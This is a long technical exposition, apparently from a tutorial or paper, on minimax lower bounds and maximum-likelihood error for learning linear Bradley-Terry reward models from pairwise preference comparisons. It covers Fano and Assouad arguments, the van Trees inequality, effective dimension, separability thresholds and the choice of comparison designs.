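Suppose we draw one of the M candidates uniformly at random and generate the choices from it. Someone who sees the choices then guesses the candidate and is wrong with probability p. Before they see the choices, their uncertainty about the candidate, measured by entropy, is log M. Afterwards, it is on average at most log 2 + p·log M. The log 2 bounds the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and the p·log M bounds the uncertainty about which candidate was drawn if the guess is wrong, weighted by the probability of a wrong guess.

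The average drop in entropy is the mutual information between the candidate and the data. It is no larger than β, the largest KL divergence between two candidates. Hence log M - β ≤ log 2 + p·log M, which rearranges to Fano's inequality:

p ≥ 1 - (β + log 2)/log M.

We can turn any estimator θ̂ into such a guess by choosing the candidate nearest to θ̂ in weighted distance. Let s be the smallest weighted distance between two candidates. If θ̂ is less than s/2 from the true candidate, the triangle inequality makes that candidate the nearest one, so the guess is right. A wrong guess therefore means a squared error of at least s²/4. The expected squared error averaged over the candidates is then at least p·s²/4, so it is at least that large for some candidate.

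In our set s² ≥ δ²/8, so the worst-case error is at least pδ²/32. Choose δ² = d·log 2/(4n). Then

- β ≤ nδ²/8 = d·log 2/32, and log M ≥ d·log 2/8, so β/log M ≤ 1/4;
- log 2/log M ≤ 8/d, which is at most 1/4 when d ≥ 32.

So p is at least 1/2, and for every estimator the worst-case error is at least

δ²/64 = d·log 2/(256n) ≈ 0.0027·d/n.

We still have to check that the candidates are allowed, which means that none is longer than B. Since U preserves lengths and every entry of z is 0 or 1,

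|θ_z|² = (δ²/d) · sum over j of zⱼ/κⱼ ≤ (δ²/d)·tr(Σ⁻¹) = log 2·tr(Σ⁻¹)/(4n).

This is at most B² when n ≥ (log 2)·tr(Σ⁻¹)/(4B²), or about 0.17·tr(Σ⁻¹)/B². With this condition and d ≥ 32, the first proof is complete. It applies to any estimator, even one that knows the list of candidates.

The constant is small because of how the proof works. If we use all e^(9d/32) vectors from the greedy construction and choose δ again, the constant rises to about 0.018 for large d. The proofVs larger loss comes from counting only complete misidentifications and giving each the smallest possible error. Adding up the errors by coordinate makes more sense, because an estimator that gets most of the d coordinates slightly wrong has a large total error.

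### A shorter proof with d sign tests

The lemma that does this is named after Patrice Assouad. The candidates are now

θ_v = ε · U D^(-1/2) v for every vector v of d signs (each entry +1 or -1).

The parameter in the new coordinates is w = D^(1/2)Uᵀθ. The candidates are the 2^d corners of a cube, where each wⱼ is either ε or -ε. The covariance-weighted error is the sum of (ŵⱼ-wⱼ)² over the d coordinates.

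Two corners that differ only in the sign of coordinate j have squared weighted distance (2ε)² = 4ε², so the KL divergence is at most nε²/2. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Pinsker's inequality bounds it by the square root of half the KL divergence, which here is at most ε√n/2.

The sign of ŵⱼ serves as a guess at the sign of wⱼ. For any test between two distributions, the two error probabilities add to at least 1 minus the total variation distance. Averaged over the two corners, the guess is therefore wrong with probability at least ½(1 - ε√n/2). When it is wrong, ŵⱼ and wⱼ are on opposite sides of zero, so the squared error in that coordinate is at least ε².

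All 2^d corners can be paired up in this way for each coordinate. Averaging over the corners and adding the coordinates gives

average expected error ≥ (dε²/2)(1 - ε√n/2).

If ε is too small, wrong signs cost little, and if it is too large, the signs are easy to guess. The right-hand side is largest at ε = 4/(3√n), where the guess is wrong at least one time in six:

(d/2) · 16/(9n) · (1/3) = 8d/(27n) ≈ 0.30·d/n.

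The error at the worst corner is at least the average error over the corners, which proves the bound. This proof works for every d, whereas the proof with Fano's inequality needed d ≥ 32.

In the earlier example with two features, Σ = diag(1, 0.01) and n = 10,000, so ε = 0.0133 and the four candidates are (±0.0133, ±0.133). The maximum likelihood estimator has standard errors of 0.02 and 0.2, so each weight is two thirds of a standard error from zero. Changing the sign of either weight changes each reward difference by 0.027, which moves the probability of a choice by less than 0.7 percentage points. The maximum likelihood estimator gets each sign wrong about 25% of the time, compared with the guaranteed minimum of 17%. Its expected covariance-weighted error is about 0.0008, and the lower bound is 0.00006.

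The sign tests also give a bound on the plain squared error, because |θ̂-θ|² is the sum of (ŵⱼ-wⱼ)²/κⱼ. Weighting each coordinate by 1/κⱼ changes the bound from 8d/(27n) to

8·tr(Σ⁻¹)/(27n).

In the example this is 0.0030, compared with 0.0404 for maximum likelihood. In a 2015 draft of their paper, Shah and colleagues conjectured that the minimax risk for separate items also has this form, a constant times the sum of the reciprocals of the nonzero eigenvalues, divided by n. They proved it for numerical reports of score differences, but their lower bound for choices depends on the eigenvalues in a more complicated way. For the Bradley-Terry model, the argument using sign tests proves the conjectured lower bound when n is large enough for the candidates to be allowed.

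### How many comparisons does the bound need?

Every corner of the cube has squared length ε²·tr(Σ⁻¹) = 16·tr(Σ⁻¹)/(9n). This must be at most B², so n must be at least 16·tr(Σ⁻¹)/(9B²). In the example, tr(Σ⁻¹) = 101 and B = 1, so the bound applies with at least 180 comparisons.

The rule "always answer 0", which makes some condition on n necessary, also limits how far the proof's condition, n ≥ 16d/(9κB²), could be weakened. If all eigenvalues of Σ equal κ, the rule has an error of at most κB², so the claimed lower bound would be false for n below 8d/(27κB²). The proof's threshold is therefore at most six times larger than necessary in this case.

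The product κB² is the largest mean squared reward difference that any parameter within the length limit can give. If κB² is about 1, about 2d comparisons are enough for the bound to apply.

The condition is much more demanding if the reward bound and the feature bound stay fixed while d grows. The trace of Σ is the mean squared length of the feature differences, which is at most 4L². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, tr(Σ)·tr(Σ⁻¹) ≥ d², so tr(Σ⁻¹) ≥ d²/(4L²), and the condition implies

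n ≥ 4d²/(9L²B²).

With 4,096 features and reward differences of at most 5, that is about 1.2 million comparisons. With fewer comparisons, this proof doesn't give the full d/n bound, and for evenly spread features the bound is false when n is small enough. With such features, the mean squared reward difference over the pairs is at most 25/4,096 ≈ 0.006 for every allowed θ\*, so an estimator that always answers 0 is already accurate. A large dimension makes estimation hard only if the rewards also vary enough for the error to matter.

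When only some directions violate the condition, we can set wⱼ = 0 in those directions for every candidate and vary the sign of wⱼ only in the other k directions. The bound becomes 8k/(27n), and the condition involves only the k remaining eigenvalues.

For example, suppose that 50 of 100 features have variance 1, the other 50 have variance 0.0001, all are uncorrelated, and B = 1. The bound with d = 100 applies only when there are at least about 889,000 comparisons. The bound with k = 50 requires only 89, and at n = 10,000 it shows that the worst-case error is at least 0.0015. The same approach works when Σ isn't invertible, with the rank of Σ in place of d.

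### The published proofs

Theorem 1(a) of Shah and colleagues is the bound for separate items, where Σ is the Laplacian matrix of the comparison graph. If n is at least a constant times σ²tr(Σ†)/(ζB²), then every estimator has a worst-case error of at least a constant times σ²d/(ζn). The matrix Σ† is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros unchanged. The noise level σ is 1 in the model used here, and B limits each score rather than the length of the whole vector. The proof uses Fano's inequality and a Gilbert-Varshamov code, stretched by the inverse square roots of the eigenvalues as above. The case of nine or fewer items is proved separately, with three candidates.

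The constant ζ appears because their theorem covers other models of choice besides Bradley-Terry, so they can't use the second derivative of log(1+e^t). They bound the KL divergence of one comparison by (p-q)²/(q(1-q)), where p and q are the two choice probabilities. They then take the steepest slope of F for the numerator and the most lopsided allowed probability for the denominator, which leads to

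ζ = max F' / [F(2B/σ)(1 - F(2B/σ))].

In the Bradley-Terry model F' = F(1-F), so the slope is small exactly where the probabilities are lopsided. Combining the largest slope with the most lopsided probabilities, as ζ does, therefore makes the bound looser than necessary. With σ = 1, the definition gives ζ = 0.25/0.105 ≈ 2.38 for B = 1 (the paper prints 1.43) and about 38 for B = 2.5. The direct argument replaces ζ with 1/8 for every B. The factor 1/ζ in the theorem makes the lower bound shrink as the reward bound B grows, but for Bradley-Terry choices this happens only because of the method of proof.

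The last step of the argument gives the square of max F' in the numerator. Yao and colleagues use this square and obtain a smaller constant. For B = L = σ = 1 they print 1.99, although their definition gives 0.32. Their lower bound is for weight vectors with only a few nonzero entries, and its sample-size condition contains the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ instead of the trace of the inverse.

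For reward models with general features, Zhu and colleagues only cite the argument of Shah and colleagues. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024) write it out in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*. They study how much less accurate the estimate becomes when annotators' privacy is protected, and the first half of their proof gives the d/n bound without privacy. The second half keeps the same candidates and changes only the KL bound, because the candidates are harder to tell apart when annotators randomise their choices before handing them over.

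Chowdhury and colleagues weight the error by Σ + λI, so their version also works when Σ isn't invertible. They bound the KL divergence of one comparison by (t'-t)², eight times the value above. They use Assouad's lemma only for the plain squared error, because they find it "somewhat difficult" to build a cube of candidates in the weighted distance. But the scaling they apply to their binary vectors also turns the 2^d sign vectors into such a cube, as in the shorter proof above.

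Filling in the constants that these proofs leave open shows how much the choice of argument matters. One correction is necessary first. Shah and colleagues state Fano's lemma with a factor of 1/2 in front of the squared separation, but the triangle inequality gives 1/4, the factor that Chowdhury and colleagues use. With 1/4 throughout and large d, the results are:

| Argument | Bound on KL for one comparison | Constant in front of d/n |
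|---|---|---|
| Fano, Shah and colleagues, B = σ = 1 | 2.38(t'-t)² | 0.00001 |
| Fano, Chowdhury and colleagues, best scale | (t'-t)² | 0.0005 |
| Fano, with 2^(d/8) candidates | (t'-t)²/8 | 0.0027 |
| Assouad | (t'-t)²/8 | 0.30 |

Every row gives the same rate, and the constant doesn't matter for a theorem about rates. It does matter for judging whether 50,000 comparisons could be enough. With 1,000 features, the first row guarantees only that the error is at least 0.0000002, which is almost useless for that purpose. The last row guarantees an error of at least 0.006, provided the condition on n holds. The Cramér-Rao calculation for unbiased estimators suggested a constant of 4, and the van Trees inequality, a Bayesian version of the Cramér-Rao bound, closes most of the remaining gap for large n.

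The published proofs also require the weights to sum to zero, and they meet this requirement in different ways. For separate items, the all-ones vector is an eigenvector of the Laplacian with eigenvalue 0. Shah and colleagues set the coordinate for this eigenvector to zero in every binary vector, and the other eigenvectors are orthogonal to it, so the scores sum to zero. Chowdhury and colleagues halve the dimension, which changes only the constant. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) uses a Gilbert-Varshamov code and Fano's inequality to prove a different lower bound on learning from preferences. Its code words are balanced, so the differences between candidates sum to zero.

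### Candidates away from zero

All the candidates so far lie close to θ = 0, where annotators are nearly indifferent. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar bound away from θ = 0 in a related problem, where the data are an expert's actions instead of comparisons. Its candidates lie in a small ellipsoid around an arbitrary parameter θ₀. However small a neighbourhood of θ₀ we choose, once n is large enough, every estimator has an error of order d/n with probability at least one half at some parameter in that neighbourhood. The error is weighted by a curvature matrix, which plays the role of the information matrix.

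We can move the sign tests in the same way. Choose θ₀ with length less than B, and use d directions that are orthogonal under both J(θ₀) and Σ, scaled so that each has length 1 under J(θ₀). For large n, the KL divergence between two parameters near θ₀ that differ by h is about ½hᵀJ(θ₀)h. Repeating the calculation with this value gives a worst-case error near θ₀ of at least about

(2/27)·tr(ΣJ(θ₀)⁻¹).

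At θ₀ = 0 the information matrix is nΣ/4, which gives the lower bound 8d/(27n) again. Everywhere else J(θ₀) is at most nΣ/4, so the lower bound is at least as large. If every pair in the data has a reward difference of 2 or -2 under θ₀, then J(θ₀) = 0.105·nΣ and the lower bound is about 0.71·d/n. With differences of 5 or -5 it is about 11·d/n. The worst case for a developer is therefore a θ\* that gives most pairs a large reward difference, and it gets worse as the reward bound grows. This agrees with the result of Shah and colleagues that the minimax risk is infinite without a reward bound.

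## How close does maximum likelihood come to the bound?

The lower bound of 0.30·d/n holds for every estimator, including maximum likelihood. With many comparisons per feature and nearly indifferent annotators, maximum likelihood has an error of about 4d/n, and a sharper lower bound shows that no estimator can guarantee a smaller one. The error of maximum likelihood is much larger when annotators strongly favor one item in most pairs, or when n is only a few times d.

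### An upper bound for every n

Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues is the source of the bound with λ in the discussion of directions without variance. With probability at least 1 - δ,

(θ̂-θ\*)ᵀ(Σ+λI)(θ̂-θ\*) ≤ C · [ (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ],

where C is a universal constant and θ̂ maximises the likelihood over parameters of length at most B. The lemma as printed has F'(LB) for γ, but its proof correctly uses F'(2LB).

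Suppose first that Σ is invertible and λ = 0. Let Δ = θ̂-θ\* be the error, and let g = ∇ℓ(θ\*)/n be the gradient of the average log-likelihood at θ\*. This gradient is the average of (yᵢ - F(θ\*·xᵢ))xᵢ over the pairs. The proof requires a lower limit on the curvature of the log-likelihood and an upper limit on the size of g.

The average log-likelihood has second derivative -J(θ)/n, and J(θ)/n ≥ γΣ for every allowed θ. As we move from θ\* to θ̂, the slope in direction Δ therefore falls by at least γΔᵀΣΔ. The slope starts at g·Δ. At θ̂ it can't be negative, because a step back towards θ\* would then increase the likelihood. Hence

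γΔᵀΣΔ ≤ g·Δ ≤ √(gᵀΣ⁻¹g) · √(ΔᵀΣΔ),

where the second step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Dividing and squaring gives ΔᵀΣΔ ≤ gᵀΣ⁻¹g/γ².

Since yᵢ has mean F(θ\*·xᵢ), the gradient g has mean zero. Its covariance matrix is J(θ\*)/n², which is at most Σ/(4n). The expected value of gᵀΣ⁻¹g is therefore at most d/(4n): each of the d directions contributes at most 1/(4n), however little the features vary in it. Together, the two steps give

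E[(θ̂-θ\*)ᵀΣ(θ̂-θ\*)] ≤ d/(4γ²n).

Zhu and colleagues compare the values of the likelihood at θ̂ and θ\* instead of the slopes. They omit the factor of 1/2 that Taylor's theorem then puts in front of the curvature term. This omission affects only the constant C, and the factor doesn't arise in the argument with slopes.

To get a bound that holds with probability 1 - δ, they replace the expected value of gᵀΣ⁻¹g with a tail bound, which adds the log(1/δ). Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give explicit constants. For linear rewards and λ = 0, they bound the squared error by

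(d + 2√(d·log(2/δ)) + 2·log(2/δ))/(ζ²n),

where ζ is the smallest value of F' over the pairs in the data and the allowed parameters. With d = 1,000 and δ = 0.01 the numerator is about 1,156, so 99% confidence adds only 16% to d. Their bound is more precise than the lemma, but it still contains the inverse square of the smallest slope.

If Σ isn't invertible, we add γλ|Δ|² to both sides of the curvature inequality. The bound |Δ| ≤ 2B then gives the last term of the lemma.

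The bound holds for every n, but for small n it is too weak to be useful. If all reward differences are between -2 and 2, so that 2LB = 2, then γ is about 0.105 and the expected error is at most 23d/n. Always estimating 0 gives an error of at most 4, so the bound improves on this only when n is more than about 6d. If 2LB = 5, n must be more than about 230d for the bound to improve on always estimating 0.

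### The error in large samples

Let H = J(θ\*)/n be the average information per comparison. In large samples θ̂ has a covariance matrix of about J(θ\*)⁻¹ = H⁻¹/n, so the expected covariance-weighted error is approximately

tr(ΣH⁻¹)/n.

Since γΣ ≤ H ≤ Σ/4, this lies between 4d/n and d/(γn). (Without a limit on the length of θ, the estimate can be infinite with a small probability at any n, and then the expectation doesn't exist. With the reward bound the expectation exists, and for large n the bound has almost no effect on the estimate if θ\* is shorter than B.)

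The large-sample error contains at most one factor of 1/γ, while the upper bound that holds for every n contains two. When annotators nearly always agree, the likelihood is flat, which makes the estimate less precise. But their choices also have little randomness, so g is small. In large samples the same matrix H describes both effects, so one factor cancels. The proof of the lemma keeps both factors because it uses the smallest possible F' for the curvature and the largest for the randomness, although no pair can have both.

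If we measure the error by log-loss, the cancellation is complete. The excess log-loss of θ̂ is the amount by which its average loss on new choices exceeds that of θ\*. For new choices on the pairs in the data, it is the average KL divergence per comparison, which is about ½ΔᵀHΔ. Its expected value is

½·tr(HH⁻¹)/n = d/(2n),

whatever Σ and θ\* are. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, recall the full limit: 2n times the excess log-loss approaches a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d.

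A good log-loss on held-out choices is therefore weak evidence that the reward differences are accurate. With 1,000 comparisons per feature, the expected excess log-loss is 0.0005 whether annotators are nearly indifferent on every pair or every pair has a reward difference of 3 or -3. The mean squared error of the reward differences is 0.004 in the first case and 0.022 in the second.

### A sharper lower bound

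Near θ\* = 0, maximum likelihood's large-sample error of 4d/n is 13.5 times the lower bound from Assouad's lemma. Almost all of this gap exists because the lower bound is loose. The van Trees inequality (1968) gives a tighter bound that closes the gap when n is large.

Suppose there is a single unknown number v, drawn at random from a density q that falls to zero at the ends of its range. The inequality says that every estimator v̂, biased or not, has

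average squared error ≥ 1/(average information in the data about v + I(q)),

where the average is over v and the data, and I(q) is the integral of q'²/q. A narrow density has a large I(q), because knowing q then already determines v quite well.

*The van Trees inequality in the spirit of Hájek and Le Cam* (Gassiat and Stoltz, 2024) proves the inequality under very weak conditions. For choice data, the proof is short. Let s be the derivative of log[q(v) p(data | v)] with respect to v. Integration by parts gives E[(v̂-v)s] = 1, because q is zero at the ends of its interval. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average squared error is then at least 1/E[s²], and E[s²] is the denominator above. The Cramér-Rao bound for biased estimators contains the derivative of the bias, but here averaging over v removes it.

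To apply this to reward models, let κⱼ again be the eigenvalues of Σ and let vⱼ be the component of θ along the j-th eigenvector. Suppose the allowed parameters include a box in which each vⱼ lies between -bⱼ and bⱼ. The covariance-weighted error is

sum over j of κⱼ(v̂ⱼ-vⱼ)².

Draw each vⱼ independently from the density cos²(πv/(2bⱼ))/bⱼ, which vanishes at ±bⱼ and has I(q) = π²/bⱼ². With the other components held fixed, the data have an information of at most nκⱼ/4 about vⱼ. Applying the inequality to each direction and adding up gives, for every estimator,

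worst-case error ≥ sum over j of κⱼ/(nκⱼ/4 + π²/bⱼ²).

As with the sign tests, the worst case is at least as large as the average over the random draw. As n grows, the terms π²/bⱼ² become negligible and the sum approaches 4d/n. *The augmented van Trees inequality* (2026) notes that the inequality gives sharp constants in this way for parametric problems, but that other methods can do better when the unknown is a whole function.

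If the only limit is |θ| ≤ B, the box has to fit inside a ball of radius B. With bⱼ² proportional to 1/κⱼ, the bound becomes

4d/(n + 4π²·tr(Σ⁻¹)/B²),

for every n. It is larger than the bound from Assouad's lemma once n exceeds about 3.2·tr(Σ⁻¹)/B². In the example with confirmed claims and length, it is 0.00057, compared with 0.00006 from Assouad's lemma and an error of about 0.0008 for maximum likelihood.

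A small box around another parameter θ₀ gives a similar result. If we use directions that are orthogonal under both J(θ₀) and Σ, the lower bound approaches tr(ΣH⁻¹)/n for large n, with H evaluated at θ₀. This equals the large-sample error of maximum likelihood at θ₀, so no other estimator can do better throughout a fixed neighbourhood of any θ₀ as n grows.

### Effective dimension

The bound for the box also covers features that hardly vary. We can write it as 4·d_eff/n, where

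d_eff = sum over j of κⱼ/(κⱼ + 4π²/(n·bⱼ²)).

This is the effective dimension, to which each direction contributes between 0 and 1. The contribution is one half when the data and the density q provide equal information about vⱼ, which means nκⱼ/4 = π²/bⱼ². A direction with much less variance than this contributes almost nothing, because an error in vⱼ has little effect on the reward differences. Its term in the lower bound is about κⱼbⱼ²/π², however small n is.

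In the earlier example, 50 of the 100 uncorrelated features have variance 1 and the other 50 have variance 0.0001. Setting every bⱼ to 0.1 makes the box just fit inside the ball with B = 1.

| Comparisons | Effective dimension | Lower bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 0.040 |
| 10,000 | 35.9 | 0.014 |
| 1,000,000 | 51.0 | 0.00020 |
| 100,000,000 | 85.8 | 0.0000034 |

With a million comparisons, the 50 features with low variance together count as little more than one feature. With 10,000 comparisons, the bound from Assouad's lemma was 0.0015, about a tenth of the value in the table.

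An explicit estimator shows that directions with little variance really do cost little. Suppose annotators report reward differences as numbers, with a noise standard deviation of 2. If we estimate each vⱼ by least squares and shrink it towards zero by the best factor for its bⱼ, the worst-case error over the box is

sum over j of κⱼ/(nκⱼ/4 + 1/bⱼ²).

This is the lower bound with π² replaced by 1, so it is at most about ten times as large. When the data are choices, maximum likelihood with a penalty of 1/bⱼ² on each squared component behaves almost the same way, as long as the reward differences are small. Without a penalty or an active limit on θ, maximum likelihood has a large-sample error of at least 4d/n, where d is the full dimension, because it also estimates directions that the data barely constrain.

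### The cost of large rewards

For maximum likelihood, the upper bound d/(4γ²n) is larger than 4d/n by a factor of 1/(16γ²). For large LB, γ is close to e^(-2LB), so this factor grows roughly like e^(4LB). The following table gives the constants in front of d/n:

| Largest reward difference, 2LB | γ | 1/γ² | Upper bound for every n | Largest possible large-sample error | Error near θ\* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
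| 1 | 0.197 | 26 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 91 | 23 | 9.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 22,600 | 5,700 | 150 | 4 |

The factor 1/(16γ²) is the product of two factors of 1/(4γ). The first comes from the proof of the upper bound, which combines the smallest curvature with the largest randomness, and it disappears for large n. The second comes from the uninformative pairs. When nearly every pair is lopsided under θ\*, the van Trees inequality shows that no estimator can remove it. Each factor is about 2.4 at 2LB = 2 and about 38 at 2LB = 5.

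With more than one feature and an invertible Σ, the error can't quite reach d/(γn). A pair has a reward difference of exactly 2LB only if x is parallel to θ\*, and if every pair were like that, the data would cover only one direction. But the error can come close. Suppose 2LB = 5, every pair has a reward difference of 4.5 or -4.5, and the feature differences vary in all the directions orthogonal to θ\*. Then the large-sample error is 92d/n, so the exponential growth does occur for some datasets.

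For other datasets the cost is much lower, because even when rewards are large, many pairs may be nearly tied. Suppose the feature differences are normally distributed, and let s be the root-mean-square reward difference. About a fraction 1/s of the pairs then have a reward difference small enough to be informative. Chardon and colleagues show that for s above about 2.7, the information per comparison is of order 1/s in directions that don't affect the size of the rewards and of order 1/s³ along θ\* itself. Working out the constants for large s gives a large-sample error of about

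(2.5·s·(d-1) + 0.76·s³)/n.

At s = 10 this is roughly 25d/n + 760/n. If every reward difference were 10 or -10, it would be about 22,000d/n.

Chardon and colleagues also prove that, for finite n and normal features, a constant times s·d comparisons are enough for a finite estimate to exist with high probability, and its excess log-loss is then at most a constant times d/n, with no dependence on s. Up to the constant, this many comparisons are also necessary. The best earlier result for this case, by Ostrovskii and Bach, required n to be of order s⁸d, ignoring logarithms, and its bound on the excess log-loss had an extra factor of s³.

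This doesn't require normal features, but light tails are not enough. Among the pairs that are nearly tied under θ\*, the feature differences must also vary enough in every other direction. For example, if features take only the values 1 and -1 and the reward depends on just one of them, every pair has a reward difference of s or -s, and no pair is close to a tie. When the reward instead depends equally on all d features, their effects often nearly cancel, and the results for normal features carry over up to s of order √d. A reward model could also lack near-ties if a single property, such as whether the response refuses a request, differs in every pair and dominates the choice.

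A developer who can collect new comparisons has another way to avoid the exponential scaling. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a language model that learns from new comparisons during training. R_max is the range of the rewards, the counterpart of 2LB. If the model's responses are always compared with those of a weak older version, they soon win nearly every time, and an error in the win probability then corresponds to an error about 1/F' times as large in the reward difference.

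Their algorithm therefore replaces the opponent in stages. The policy from one stage supplies the opposing responses in the next, and about R_max stages are enough. The number of comparisons needed to find a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best grows like d·R_max⁷/ε², ignoring logarithmic terms. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the bound takes the pairs as fixed and the algorithm changes them. The algorithm also only has to find a good policy, so it can leave many reward differences poorly estimated. The theorem also assumes that the choice probability itself is linear in the features, which isn't true in the linear Bradley-Terry model.

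### A few comparisons per feature

The large-sample formulas need many comparisons per feature. With fewer, the maximum likelihood estimate may not even be finite, as in the earlier example with two pairs. No finite estimate exists when the data are linearly separable, meaning that some θ gives the chosen response the higher reward in every pair.

With enough features, such a θ exists even if the choices are coin flips. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that the transition occurs at n = 2d. If the feature differences are in general position, the probability that random choices are separable is

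2^(1-n) · sum over k = 0, …, d-1 of C(n-1, k),

where C(n-1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n-1. At n = 2d this is exactly one half. With 1,000 features, it is about 99% for 1,900 comparisons and about 1.5% for 2,100. A reward model with 1,000 features could therefore agree with every one of 1,900 choices that annotators made by tossing a coin.

Larger rewards move the transition to a larger n, because consistent choices are easier to separate. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, compute where it lies for normal features when n and d grow in proportion, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends their result to elliptical distributions and other models of choice. Chardon and colleagues show that the threshold is of order s·d when the rewards are large. They point out that for n well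 below s·d but well above both s and d, θ\* usually mispredicts some of the choices. The parameters that separate the data therefore differ from θ\* and also fit the annotators' mistakes.

A reward bound or a penalty always gives a finite estimate. But when the data are separable, the constrained estimate has length exactly B, the limit set by the developer. B then determines the scale of the rewards, and the data determine only the direction of θ̂.

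Even when a finite estimate exists, it can be poor. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 choices with 800 independent normal features, or five observations per feature. They scaled the weights so that the equivalent of the reward difference had variance 5. The estimated weights were centred on about 1.5 times their true values. For features with a true weight of zero, the standard deviation of the estimate was 4.75, compared with the 2.66 predicted from the inverse information matrix. The inflated weights also pushed the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1, so the fitted model often gave near-certain predictions when the true probabilities were less extreme.

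These numbers let us calculate the error of the estimated reward differences on new pairs of the same kind. The features in the simulation have variance 1/4,000, so the noise in the 800 weights contributes 800·4.75²/4,000 ≈ 4.5. The inflation by half contributes 0.5²·5 ≈ 1.25, for a total of about 5.8, compared with about 1.4 from the large-sample formula. Always answering 0 would give an error of 5, so with five comparisons per feature, unpenalised maximum likelihood estimates reward differences less accurately than ignoring the data would. The direction of the estimated weight vector is still useful for predicting which response is better, and shrinking the weights would remove much of the error.

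Sur and Candès conclude that the common advice to collect five or ten observations per feature is unreliable when there are many features. They cite earlier work in which the normal approximation holds if d²/n tends to zero, a much stronger requirement than a fixed number of comparisons per feature. Their own theory covers the case where d/n stays fixed, and it uses d/n and the variance of the reward differences to predict the inflation and the extra variance of the estimates. A developer who can estimate the variance of the reward differences could therefore correct the scale of the fitted rewards, if the features are close to the independent ones the theory assumes.

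## Which pairs of responses should be compared?

The bounds so far take the pairs, and hence Σ, as fixed. But a developer can usually generate far more pairs than annotators can judge, so it has to choose among them. The covariance-weighted error can't guide this choice, because it measures error only on the chosen pairs and is therefore about 4d/n near θ\* = 0 for every invertible Σ. To compare two selections, we need an error measure that doesn't depend on the selection, such as the error in the weights or in the reward differences on a fixed pool of pairs.

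For estimating the weights, the natural quantity to minimize is the plain squared error. For maximum likelihood near θ\* = 0, this is about 4·tr((nΣ)⁻¹), so the least varied directions contribute most to it, as the weight on length did in the earlier example. The eigenvalues of Σ add up to at most 4L², and under that limit the error is smallest when they are all equal, which makes it d²/(L²n). The extra factor of d arises because feature differences of limited norm have to cover d directions.

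### Comparison graphs

When each item has its own score, the comparisons form a graph with one node per item and an edge between any two items that annotators compare. Σ is the graph's Laplacian, and its eigenvalues always add up to 2. Theorem 2 of Shah and colleagues shows how the shape of the graph affects the plain squared error. For every graph, the minimax risk for this error is at least a constant times d²/n once n is large enough.

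This matches their upper bound for maximum likelihood, d/(λ₂n) up to a constant, when the smallest nonzero eigenvalue λ₂ is of order 1/d. That holds for the complete graph, in which annotators compare every pair of items, for the star, in which they compare one central item with each of the others, and for expanders, which have few edges but no poorly connected parts. Paths, cycles and barbells (two complete graphs joined by a single edge) do worse, with a lower bound of order d³/n.

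We can calculate the trace directly for a given number of items. The table is for 100 items with nearly equal scores, with the comparisons spread evenly over the edges. The last column shows the number of comparisons needed for a root-mean-square error of 0.1 per score.

| Graph | Trace of the pseudo-inverse of Σ | Relative to the complete graph | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4,900 | 1 | 20,000 |
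| Two groups of 50, all pairs across groups | 4,925 | 1.005 | 20,000 |
| Star | 9,700 | 2 | 39,000 |
| Barbell | 68,500 | 14 | 274,000 |
| Cycle | 83,300 | 17 | 333,000 |
| Path | 165,000 | 34 | 660,000 |

The path does badly because errors add up along it. Each of its 99 neighbouring pairs gets n/99 comparisons, so the estimated difference between neighbours has a variance of 4·99/n = 396/n. To estimate the difference between the first and last items, we add 99 of these differences, and the variance grows to about 39,000/n. In the complete graph, the estimated difference between any two items has a variance of 396/n. The covariance-weighted error is 396/n for both graphs.

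In the barbell, a single edge connects the two halves. That edge gets only about 112 of the 274,000 comparisons, so the offset between the halves has a standard error of 0.19, even though the scores within each half are precise.

The upper bound in Theorem 2 treats every direction as if it were covered as badly as the worst one. For the path, this gives an error of order d⁴/n, although the trace is only about d³/6. Shah and colleagues also leave open whether a two-dimensional grid is optimal. Near θ\* = 0, the grid's trace is of order d² log d, slightly worse than the complete graph's.

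The complete graph on 100 items has 4,950 edges, so using all of them takes at least that many comparisons. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend an expander with few edges per item when the budget is small.

They also tested graph shapes on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The three tasks were to compare the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs, and the distances between American cities. For each task, they recruited 140 workers and randomly assigned each one to a path, a barbell, a grid, an expander or a complete graph, or about 28 workers per shape. They then repeatedly drew five workers from a group, fitted scores to their answers and measured the squared error against the true values. The complete graph generally had the smallest error and the path the largest.

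This supports the ranking of the best and worst shapes, but not the factor of 34 or the exact rates. The fitted model was Thurstone's, which replaces F with the normal distribution function, and Shah and colleagues warn that real data can depart from the predictions when the model is wrong. The questions also had correct answers, whereas annotators comparing responses can disagree without either being mistaken.

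The star's good performance depends heavily on the choice model. Annotators never compare two outer items directly, so we have to rank them by how often each one beats the centre. Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*, study a model in which the better item wins with the same probability however large the gap is. If the centre of the star is the best item, every outer item then loses equally often, and even unlimited data can't order them. More generally, they show that without a parametric model such as Bradley-Terry, a connected graph does not guarantee consistent estimation. Assigning the items to the nodes at random makes consistent estimation possible for many common graphs.

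### D-optimal and G-optimal designs

For general features, a design is a set of proportions that says what share of the comparisons each candidate pair receives. These proportions determine Σ. Statisticians have several criteria for choosing them, and near θ\* = 0 each is a function of nΣ:

- A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of nΣ, which minimises the volume of the confidence region for θ\*.
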